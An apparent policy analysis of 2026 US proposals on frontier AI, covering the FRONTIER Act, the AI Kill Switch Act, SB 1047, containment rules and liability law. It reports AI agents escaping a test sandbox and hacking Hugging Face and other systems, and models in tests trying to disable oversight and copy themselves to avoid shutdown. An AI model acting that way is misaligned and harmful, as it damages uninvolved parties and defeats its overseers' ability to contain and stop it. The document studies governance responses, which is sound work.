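Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want Congress to go further than Illinois. They introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). This was two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the sponsors had developed the bill as part of a broader legislative package, so it was hardly a reaction to the attack. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

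The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides companies into three tiers, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model by the time of release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Unlike the state laws, the bill counts any loss of control as such an incident, even if nobody is hurt.
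- A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a risk framework that meets federal minimum requirements, undergo a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, and send the Commerce Department regular summaries of the risks from internal use.
- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It needs continuous assessment by an independent verification organisation that the government has licensed.

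Under the bill, a company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a secret project and sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, and because it released nothing, it would have few duties beyond reporting incidents. The state laws have a similar gap because they also depend on revenue. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could not respond if better methods produced dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

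#### Licensed verifiers

Unlike proposals that license AI models, the bill licenses the verifiers who inspect them. An applicant submits a plan of its tests and methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who grants a licence only if the plan is adequate and the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

Unlike an Illinois auditor, the verifier then judges whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. It reports at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot suppress an unwelcome finding. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier has another seven days to state whether the response is adequate. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the verifier must file a supplementary report within a week.

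The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this design because it avoids "baking detailed technical standards into law" and draws on specialists whom government would struggle to hire. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the technology changes, while rules in a statute would stay fixed. Both arguments address the doubts about official expertise that weaken the case for licensing. But they rest on the assumption that enough qualified verifiers exist and that the companies paying them will not come to favour the most lenient.

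The sponsors anticipated some of this. The Under Secretary can order a fresh assessment to check a verifier's findings. If models that a verifier approved turn out to be unsafe, the Under Secretary must revoke its licence, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Fathom describes verifiers as accountable for real-world outcomes, but in practice they would answer to the Under Secretary, because the bill protects them from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

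Much depends on the standard that verifiers apply. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. If verifiers simply multiply probability by size, the expected loss is $1 billion, and the model passes if its expected benefits exceed that amount. A popular model's benefits could easily do so. This kind of calculation is normal in the regulation of ordinary products, but it is poorly suited to cases where the worst outcome is permanent and the people who bear the risk may not receive the benefits. It also requires a probability that nobody can yet estimate well.

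#### The power to suspend development

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover companies in every tier, including a secret laboratory that sells nothing. A verifier that finds such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

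The Secretary could act within hours through a provisional order, and could skip advance notice if the danger left no time for it. The order would last at most 45 days. The company could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and prove that the evidence supported the order. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and individuals who did so wilfully could spend up to ten years in prison.

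Anthropic had none of these protections when the government forced Fable and Mythos offline in June. The bill would also make such orders the only way federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill leaves unclear how close a disaster must be for a risk to count as "imminent". It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could act whenever such a risk exists, even if the disaster might be years away. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) repeats the definition without clarifying it. A narrower reading, which requires the disaster itself to be near, would suit an emergency power. But if a model is hiding its aims, there may be no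 sign of an approaching disaster until it is too late to issue an order, so the broad reading would be more useful for loss of control.

### Disclosing a danger and carrying on

Critics can point out that a company may disclose a danger truthfully and still release the model. Suppose a Californian developer finds a 1 percent chance that its next model will evade control and kill more than 50 people. SB 53 requires it to summarise the assessment when it releases the model and describe what it has done about the risk, but does not require it to cancel the release. According to the committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

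The duty to follow one's own framework helps only if the framework forbids the release. It may also discourage firm promises, since a company can be fined for breaking a commitment to stop at a certain level of danger but can hardly break a promise to "consider all relevant factors". SB 53 also lets a developer remove a strict promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. By mid-2026, several leading companies had weakened their voluntary promises to pause.

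People who have the information may still respond badly to it. OpenAI's staff received an alert in June, investigated it and let the tests continue. An official who reads a quarterly summary knows less than they did and, under the state laws, has no power to stop the model.

Defenders reply that disclosure changes behaviour before anyone uses a formal power. A company that has to write "we found a 1 percent chance of mass death and released the model anyway" will probably not release it, because customers, investors and its own employees would read the sentence. This is persuasive for a finding that stark, but real assessments are more likely to contain a vague estimate and a list of safeguards, which a company can publish without much embarrassment.

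A better reply is that the approach allows for stricter rules later. The California legislature wrote in SB 53 that further legislation may be needed if smaller companies' models become dangerous, and Illinois added audits less than a year after SB 53 became law. Laws that impose these duties produce evidence once they are in force, and legislators in both parties have voted for them, while the bills for bans and licences have stayed in committee.

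Lawmakers can also combine disclosure with a power to intervene, as in Europe and the FRONTIER Act. Signatories to the European code agree not to proceed when they judge a risk unacceptable, and the Commission can intervene if it disagrees with their judgment. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could find a developer's safeguards inadequate and recommend changes. The developer would have to respond, but the text does not expressly require it to adopt the changes. A very large developer could therefore publish an assessment that found its safeguards inadequate and continue, unless a catastrophe was imminent or the Under Secretary had used the rule-making power to make corrections compulsory.

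The value of incident reporting depends on how a loss of control would begin. If small failures come first, reports will reveal a pattern and legislators can tighten the rules. The incidents of 2026 fit this scenario fairly well, since they were serious enough to notice and did limited damage. If the first serious failure is irreversible, as supporters of a ban fear, a report due within 72 hours will come too late.

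## The case for containment and shutdown duties

Supporters of containment and shutdown duties want the law to ensure that developers can contain their AI systems and shut them down, since reporting an incident doesn't stop a model. They regard this as a minimum, whatever else legislators decide. People who think a loss of control is very unlikely can still want an off switch, just as a factory owner who expects no accidents still installs an emergency stop. Supporters of a ban can also want one for the models that would remain legal. The duties also don't depend on a reliable test of whether a model will stay under control, which licensing and risk assessment need but lack.

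The range of endorsements for a shutdown bill in July 2026 reflects the broad appeal of shutdown duties. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Connor Leahy of ControlAI supports the bill but says more work is needed to address the danger from superintelligence. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network makes a commercial argument for the bill. He says "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and expects customers to trust AI agents with more important work if the developer can stop them.

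### Three separate duties

Containment, shutdown capability and obedience to an official order are separate duties, and a company can meet one while failing another.

- Containment: A developer would have to keep a model inside its test environment. OpenAI's sandbox failed to do this in July. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by a think tank, reports that the agents got out through a previously unknown software vulnerability. A rule that only required companies to fix known flaws would not have stopped them.
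- Shutdown capability: A developer would have to be able to stop a model at any time. OpenAI had this ability during the July attack, but it is of little use without monitoring that tells staff when to use it.
- Official orders: A company would have to stop a model when the government told it to, even if it disagreed. The export controls of June had this effect on Anthropic.

### SB 1047 and the "full shutdown"

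SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a detailed shutdown duty. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown," according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as some expensive fine-tuned versions.

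A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model, and all copies and modified versions that the developer controlled. The developer also had to write a protocol describing when it would carry out a shutdown, publish a redacted copy, and follow the protocol. This could have committed the developer to shutting down in stated circumstances, beyond just being able to, though the developer chose the circumstances.

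The shutdown duty covered only copies "controlled by a developer", which allowed developers to keep publishing model weights. Without that limit, publishing weights would have made the duty impossible to meet, because a developer cannot switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. But the limit also excluded stolen copies and any copy that a model had made of itself on outside computers, which is the case that matters most for loss of control. The developer had to report an "escape" of the weights within 72 hours if it increased the risk of critical harm, but did not have to shut down the escaped copy.

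SB 1047 would have partly filled this gap by also requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. This would have helped against a developer who refused to stop a training run. It would rarely have applied to an escaped model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

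The state attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. A developer that had spent $100 million on computing risked a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. These fines applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer had only failed to build a shutdown capability, the attorney general might have had to ask a court to order it to build one.

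Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not mention the shutdown duty. He objected to the bill's size threshold and complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing, but agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

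The veto is therefore weak evidence against off switches. Newsom's point about settings also applies poorly to loss of control, because OpenAI's internal research model attacked Hugging Face while taking a test, not while working in a hospital or a power station.

In a statement published by the California State Senate, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, called the bill's veto a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats could appear quickly. SB 53, its milder successor, has no shutdown duty.

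### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, which weighs against the concern in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". That timing may also explain why the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that, because of this exclusion, an identical escape would apparently not trigger the bill's emergency power.

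#### Systems and companies

The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Because the threshold is in dollars rather than operations, falling prices could gradually take models out of the bill's scope. A system that needed $120 million of computing might no longer count once the same computing cost $90 million. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct this in the new definitions the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

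The bill imposes duties on a company that operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the system to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and had at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous calendar year. The company need not have trained the model itself, so a cloud provider that sells access to another firm's model could need an off switch. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

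#### Capabilities

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Within 90 days they would have to issue rules requiring each company to be able to:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce answers or actions;
- cut off users' access;
- suspend accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary considers a risk;
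- shut the system down.

Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not expressly mention stopping a training run, although "shut down" might include it. This could matter because OpenAI's agents first obtained unauthorised internet access during training, in May. The bill also sets no deadline for a shutdown to take effect and requires no drills. CISA would publish standards for shutting systems down, but they would be voluntary and due 90 days after the binding rules.

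#### Four kinds of incident

Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or sabotage of it;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment, by the system, of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
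- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Under the bill, officials could act on interference, concealment or a loss-of-control scenario before anyone came to harm. They would need to show death or damage only when acting on unintended conduct. The bill's definition of loss of control is much wider than the usual one, because it covers systems that people could easily bring back under control.

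#### From slowing down to shutting down

The bill sets out a graduated response to evidence of a credible risk of an incident. Depending on how serious and immediate the risk was, a company might slow the model down, restrict its users or computing power, disable one of its abilities, suspend it, or shut it down completely. It might also move services that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The text only requires the Secretary to consider this framework when writing the rules, although Lieu's office says the bill would establish it.

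The Secretary may issue an emergency order only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident has occurred. A credible risk is not enough. The order may require any proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown.

Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the trouble over Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the bill probably would not have helped. The government was worried about what users could do with the models' hacking skills, and merely having dangerous skills is not a covered incident under the bill.

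Under the bill, a company that receives an order would have to carry it out, notify users where practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating data, and confirm that it has complied. Officials would then verify this by audit, inspection or other checks, and the Secretary would report to Congress. Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and makes the shutdown reversible. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 days at most. Instead of a reversible shutdown, the Sanders and Casar bill would have officials supervise the destruction of a superintelligence.

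#### Challenging an order

The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, but the petition does not suspend the order. The petition fails if the Secretary does not decide within five days. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

Keeping the order in force makes sense in a real emergency, since a company could otherwise keep a dangerous model running for a week just by filing a petition. But a company that receives a mistaken order may have to stay offline for a week before the official who issued the order answers its petition.

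#### What defiance would cost

The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for violating the Act, or up to $20 million a day for violating the section on emergency orders. Both fines require notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Minor violations and technical defects do not count if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery.

A company that ignores a shutdown order, petitions at the end of the 48 hours, and waits the full five days for a decision will have defied the order for seven days. At $20 million a day, it could owe up to $140 million. The bill applies this fine in place of the smaller one.

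For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $140 million is 28 percent of a year's revenue from the model. But any company with annual revenue above $7.3 billion takes in more than $20 million a day, so it could pay the maximum fine out of sales and keep the model running. A lawsuit is probably the greater threat to the largest developers, because the Secretary could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

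Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it doesn't, he can reintroduce the bill in January as House Democratic caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber.

### Who requires containment?

Neither SB 1047 nor H.R. 9917 expressly requires a developer to keep a model inside a sandbox. SB 1047 required cybersecurity, mainly to keep intruders away from the model. It also required reasonable care against critical harms, which a court might have read to include a secure test environment. H.R. 9917 treats some of the behaviour involved in an escape as an incident, but does not require a barrier to prevent an escape.

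S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, would require the Energy Department's testing programme to develop "recommended containment protocols" from its results. A developer would face a fine for refusing to take part in the programme, but not for ignoring the recommendations.

The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer's risk framework to describe how it protects its model weights against unauthorised transfer, according to the U.S. House of Representatives text. This could cover a model that copies itself to an outside computer, but it would not cover agents that run on the company's own computers and attack other computers over the internet, as OpenAI's did. The list of what the framework must contain does not mention sandboxes.

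In September 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would help organisations control the AI agents on their own networks. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for finding every agent, verifying who built it, monitoring it in real time and revoking its access (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026).

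NIST would have a year to write the standards. They would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Better monitoring by potential victims is useful, as Hugging Face showed by detecting the July attack before OpenAI did. But the published summaries of the bill don't mention any duty on developers to contain their agents. The bill's supporters include network-security companies such as Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which could sell more products if organisations followed the standards.

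In August NIST also released a draft on AI data center security, Special Publication 800-239. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft analyses threats to the infrastructure used to train and run models, and recommends basic protections. These protections are relevant to containment because barriers against intruders can also slow a model's escape. But securing a data center does not guarantee that a sandbox inside it is secure, as the agents in July reached the internet through OpenAI's own systems.

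*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for scoring a country's AI policies from 1 to 5 on 25 criteria. One criterion, "System Interfacing and Delimitation", includes containment and limits on a model's access to tools and other services. Another is whether a responsible person has the authority and the technical means to pause, restrict or retire a system.

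The framework is a scoring method and has no legal force. Under its default weights, the criterion that includes containment makes up 4 percent of the total. A country with no relevant provisions would therefore score only 0.16 points lower overall than an otherwise identical country with a perfect score on that criterion. This small difference shows why Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to look at the separate results before the total.

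Containment is hard to write into law because models keep getting better at finding flaws. A statute that prescribed particular barriers would soon be out of date. One that punished every escape would hold developers responsible for flaws nobody knew about, although some people would consider that fair.

Modest rules could still have prevented much of the trouble in 2026. If companies had been required to check the environment for an open internet connection before each hacking test, they could have found the faulty configuration behind the break-ins by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models. A rule requiring companies to stop a run after any unauthorised connection, and to resume it only with a senior person's approval, might have ended OpenAI's tests in June.

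### Copies that nobody can switch off

An off switch works only on computers that its owner can reach, so it can't stop the published copies of open models. H.R. 9917 would probably impose no duties on a company that only publishes weights, because the bill applies to those who offer a model through a hosted service or something similar.

Lieu replied in August that closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill*, 2026). The summer's events support him, but closed models' lead may not last. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026 that put leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models, and Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their systems. An off switch for today's best closed models is worth having, but within a year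 similar abilities may be available in open models that nobody can withdraw.

An escaped copy is a harder case than one a developer has published, because its location may be unknown. Stopping the original would leave the copy running. The Future of Life Institute's Hamza Chaudhry, who supports H.R. 9917, says advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown. This is a good reason to require an off switch before models get better at evading shutdown, but also a reason to doubt that the switch would be enough without containment.

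### Services that depend on the model

Shutting down a widely used model can itself do harm. If a hospital relies on the model to direct emergency calls, a sudden shutdown could endanger patients. SB 1047 required developers to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when shutting down a model. H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to consider the same risk when writing the rules.

Supporters can reply that the graduated response exists for such cases. Slowing a model down or removing one dangerous ability may be enough. An earlier version could also take over essential work, but only if it did not have the same fault and customers had prepared for the change. The bill places its duties on AI companies and does not require a hospital to keep a backup. Even so, a company may have to withdraw a dangerous model whether or not the law provides for it, and a planned shutdown will usually do less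 harm than an improvised one.

Stopping the model may also fail to stop the damage. TJ Marlin, who runs an AI governance company, told Computer Weekly that he supports such a law in principle, but that what matters is whether people can stop a system from causing harm, "regardless of whether it's on or off". For example, an agent could leave behind malicious software that keeps running after the model stops. A shutdown plan therefore needs to include finding and undoing what the model has done.

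### Would companies do only the minimum?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that a legal standard can become one "that everyone just tries to meet". Companies would then have a "false baseline of safety" and stop competing to do better. This is a real risk with a checklist, especially for containment, because a sandbox that is adequate for current models may not hold later ones.

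His argument assumes that companies compete on safety without regulation. Some do, but Anthropic still did not notice its January break-in promptly. A minimum standard would have the most effect on companies with the weakest safety practices, and updating the rules yearly would help keep it current.

Thierer also thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. The July attack supports him, because it had ended by the time OpenAI recognised the attackers as its own agents. Even if the bill had covered the test, the company could have waited until early August to report. An official order is more likely to help against a danger that lasts weeks than against an attack that lasts days, so the company's own ability to stop a model is the more valuable part of the bill.

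The rules could address both of Thierer's objections by requiring results instead of paperwork. CISA could set a maximum time for stopping every copy of a model under a company's control, and use unannounced drills to make the company prove it can meet that limit. As drafted, the bill provides for compliance checks after an emergency order, so the first full test of an off switch could come during an emergency.

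## The case for relying on liability and existing law

A rule that specifies how developers must contain a model can go out of date as models improve. Liability law lets developers choose the method and determines only who pays when something goes wrong. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find precautions that work, and it usually knows its own model better than any official.

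Liability addresses what economists call an externality, a cost that one party's activity imposes on others. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's test but had to rebuild machines because of it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability deals with this problem directly, by making the developer bear the cost.

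Supporters also point out that much of the necessary law already exists. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI providers, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much to restrain AI companies while Congress is deadlocked. Clarkson earns money from such cases, but courts can hear them without a new statute.

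### Three standards

Tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful harm, offers three main standards for a model that acts in a way nobody intended.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. The victim doesn't have to show that anyone wanted the model to misbehave, because the court examines what people did, including whether the developer tested the model properly, kept it in a secure environment and monitored it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main standard. He says it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and that it can cover models used only internally and weights that are published or stolen.

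Ramakrishnan wants courts to correct two weaknesses in negligence law. First, the victim has to prove that the developer was careless, but the developer holds most of the evidence. He suggests that when a model has plainly malfunctioned, a jury should be free to find the developer careless without further proof. Second, negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses, so a customer defrauded by a badly tested AI sales agent may have no claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan would extend the developer's duty of care to cover AI conduct that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it.

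Product liability makes a company liable for defects in what it sells, sometimes even if it was careful. This suits unintended behaviour, since a car with failing brakes is defective whatever its maker intended. However, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. One court treated Character Technologies' chatbot as a product, which let claims against the company proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. Even if other courts agree, product liability generally covers only what companies sell or distribute, so it would probably not cover the internal model behind most of the July attack.

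Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm caused, whether or not the defendant was careless. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which can injure bystanders even when everyone is careful. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category. Porcaro (2026) applies the idea to the July attack in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. He sees a practical advantage in not requiring a jury to decide what careful AI research looks like, but admits that courts have usually reserved this standard for physical danger, not stolen data. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that if courts see AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers.

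The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most for a careful company. Under negligence, a developer that takes every reasonable precaution pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to run fewer risky tests. Under strict liability, it would pay for those accidents too. Sarel's *Restraining ChatGPT* treats this as a question of activity levels, meaning how much of something a company does as well as how carefully it does it.

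Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm although it receives only part of the benefit. A developer might then withhold useful abilities, including tools that defenders need. It might also run fewer safety tests, since the public benefits when a developer learns how dangerous its model is, but the developer would pay for any accident.

Courts must also decide who pays. In an Australian case that Axios describes, a user asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The model's developer, the company that built the agent, the cloud provider and the user might all share the blame.

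### Lawyers look at the July attack

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's computers without authorisation, but nobody at OpenAI intended them to. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, no court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

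Cohen and her colleagues see a possible way round the difficulty. One part of the Act covers anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could argue that switching off a model's safeguards and telling it to exploit software was reckless if the model had even a restricted internet connection. Victims could sue on the same theory, because the Act allows claims for damages by anyone who suffers loss from a violation.

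This argument is weaker than it first appears, because the access has to be intentional even though recklessness is enough for the damage. The two precedents in the alert don't solve this problem, since the access in both was intended. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from its creator, but he had written it to spread. In a 2021 case, Porsche deliberately sent a software update to customers' cars and caused unintended damage. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted its agents to stay in the sandbox. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, also doubts that criminal hacking law reaches as far as consumer law does.

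Companies still have reason to be cautious, because Trump's June executive order tells the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases involving AI. Cohen and her co-authors advise companies to record why they weakened a safeguard and who approved it, since a documented risk assessment can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. But a record showing that staff understood the danger and went ahead could help the prosecution.

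Negligence fits the facts better. In *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, published three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Zick (2026) pointed to the company's deliberate decision to disable the filters and run the models in an environment that could not hold them. He wrote that this "begins to look like" a failure of reasonable care, particularly because an uninvolved company, Hugging Face, suffered the harm. Hugging Face could still struggle to recover its costs if a court regarded them as purely financial.

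The disclosures should also make the next case easier to prove, because a company is negligent only if the risk was foreseeable. Before July, a developer could have argued that nobody expected agents to leave a test and attack a third party. No leading laboratory can easily argue that now. OpenAI may have been unable to argue it even in July, since its staff had already seen warning signs in May and June.

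The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) relies on similar facts in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. The suit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). LASST accuses the company of violating California's anti-hacking law and wants a court to order OpenAI to keep its agents out of other people's computers and change its development practices. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*).

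LASST's claim to have suffered harm is probably a weak point. It says it had to divert staff and money to explain the incident to regulators and the public, a much less direct harm than having its own servers broken into. Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, is not part of the case and worked with OpenAI on the response, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

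### The Federal Trade Commission

Public agencies can enforce existing law even if no victim sues. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). According to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*, the agency asked for marketing materials, privacy policies and documents on AI agents that had entered corporate and government systems.

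The FTC did not need a new statute for this because it can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The request for marketing materials makes sense because a company can deceive customers about the safety of its agents without intending a break-in. An unfairness case could be harder because the known harm in July was limited and fell mainly on a company. In a 2024 dissent, Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, insisted that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that people could not avoid.

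Ferguson has said he will resist describing agents as actors that "break loose", because developers are responsible for tools that follow instructions (The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct*). This rules out the excuse that the AI acted alone, but it poorly describes what happened in July, because OpenAI had told its agents to hack only inside the test. If officials assume that every agent did what it was told, they may overlook the failures of control that developers most need to fix.

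The states are also using existing powers. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the attack, according to Axios. National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) reports that Florida had already sued OpenAI in June for allegedly concealing ChatGPT's risks, on grounds that include negligence and strict liability.

### Bills that would make it easier to sue

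In 2025, California passed AB 316, which prevents defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The law doesn't create a new duty, so a victim still has to prove the rest of the claim, such as that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm.

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create federal product liability for AI. It would settle whether AI is a product by defining it as one. A product's design would include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not treat an unplanned ability as separate from the product. Developers would be strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects even if they had taken all possible care. Victims could also claim for financial harm, which negligence law often excludes.

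Under the proposed AI LEAD Act, a victim could sue the business that used an AI system if the system's developer were insolvent or outside the court's reach. This protects victims but could ruin a small company that had no way to inspect the model. The bill would cover harm that happened before it became law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. But courts would judge defects as of the time of sale or distribution, so the bill would do little about a model that escapes before release. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists the bill only as introduced.

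The European Union has gone further by enacting a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. A person injured by defective software will not have to prove negligence, and courts can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

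The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes caused by general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would apply if a model caused at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, while businesses that only used the model would be exempt. The law would probably not have covered the July attack, and a company responsible for a much larger disaster might be unable to pay.

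### A shield for developers that publish safety reports

Illinois considered the opposite approach in SB 3444, which is separate from the audit law the state enacted in July. Under the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it would generally have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on the model. The bill defined critical harms as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

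OpenAI supported the bill. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". A liability shield can encourage publication and give developers more certainty about the cost of a disaster, but this one would have removed negligence claims in the cases where victims needed them most. A developer whose careless testing led to $900 million of damage could have been liable, but it could have owed nothing if the damage had reached $1 billion. The bill required a protocol to cover a list of topics but did not require it to be adequate.

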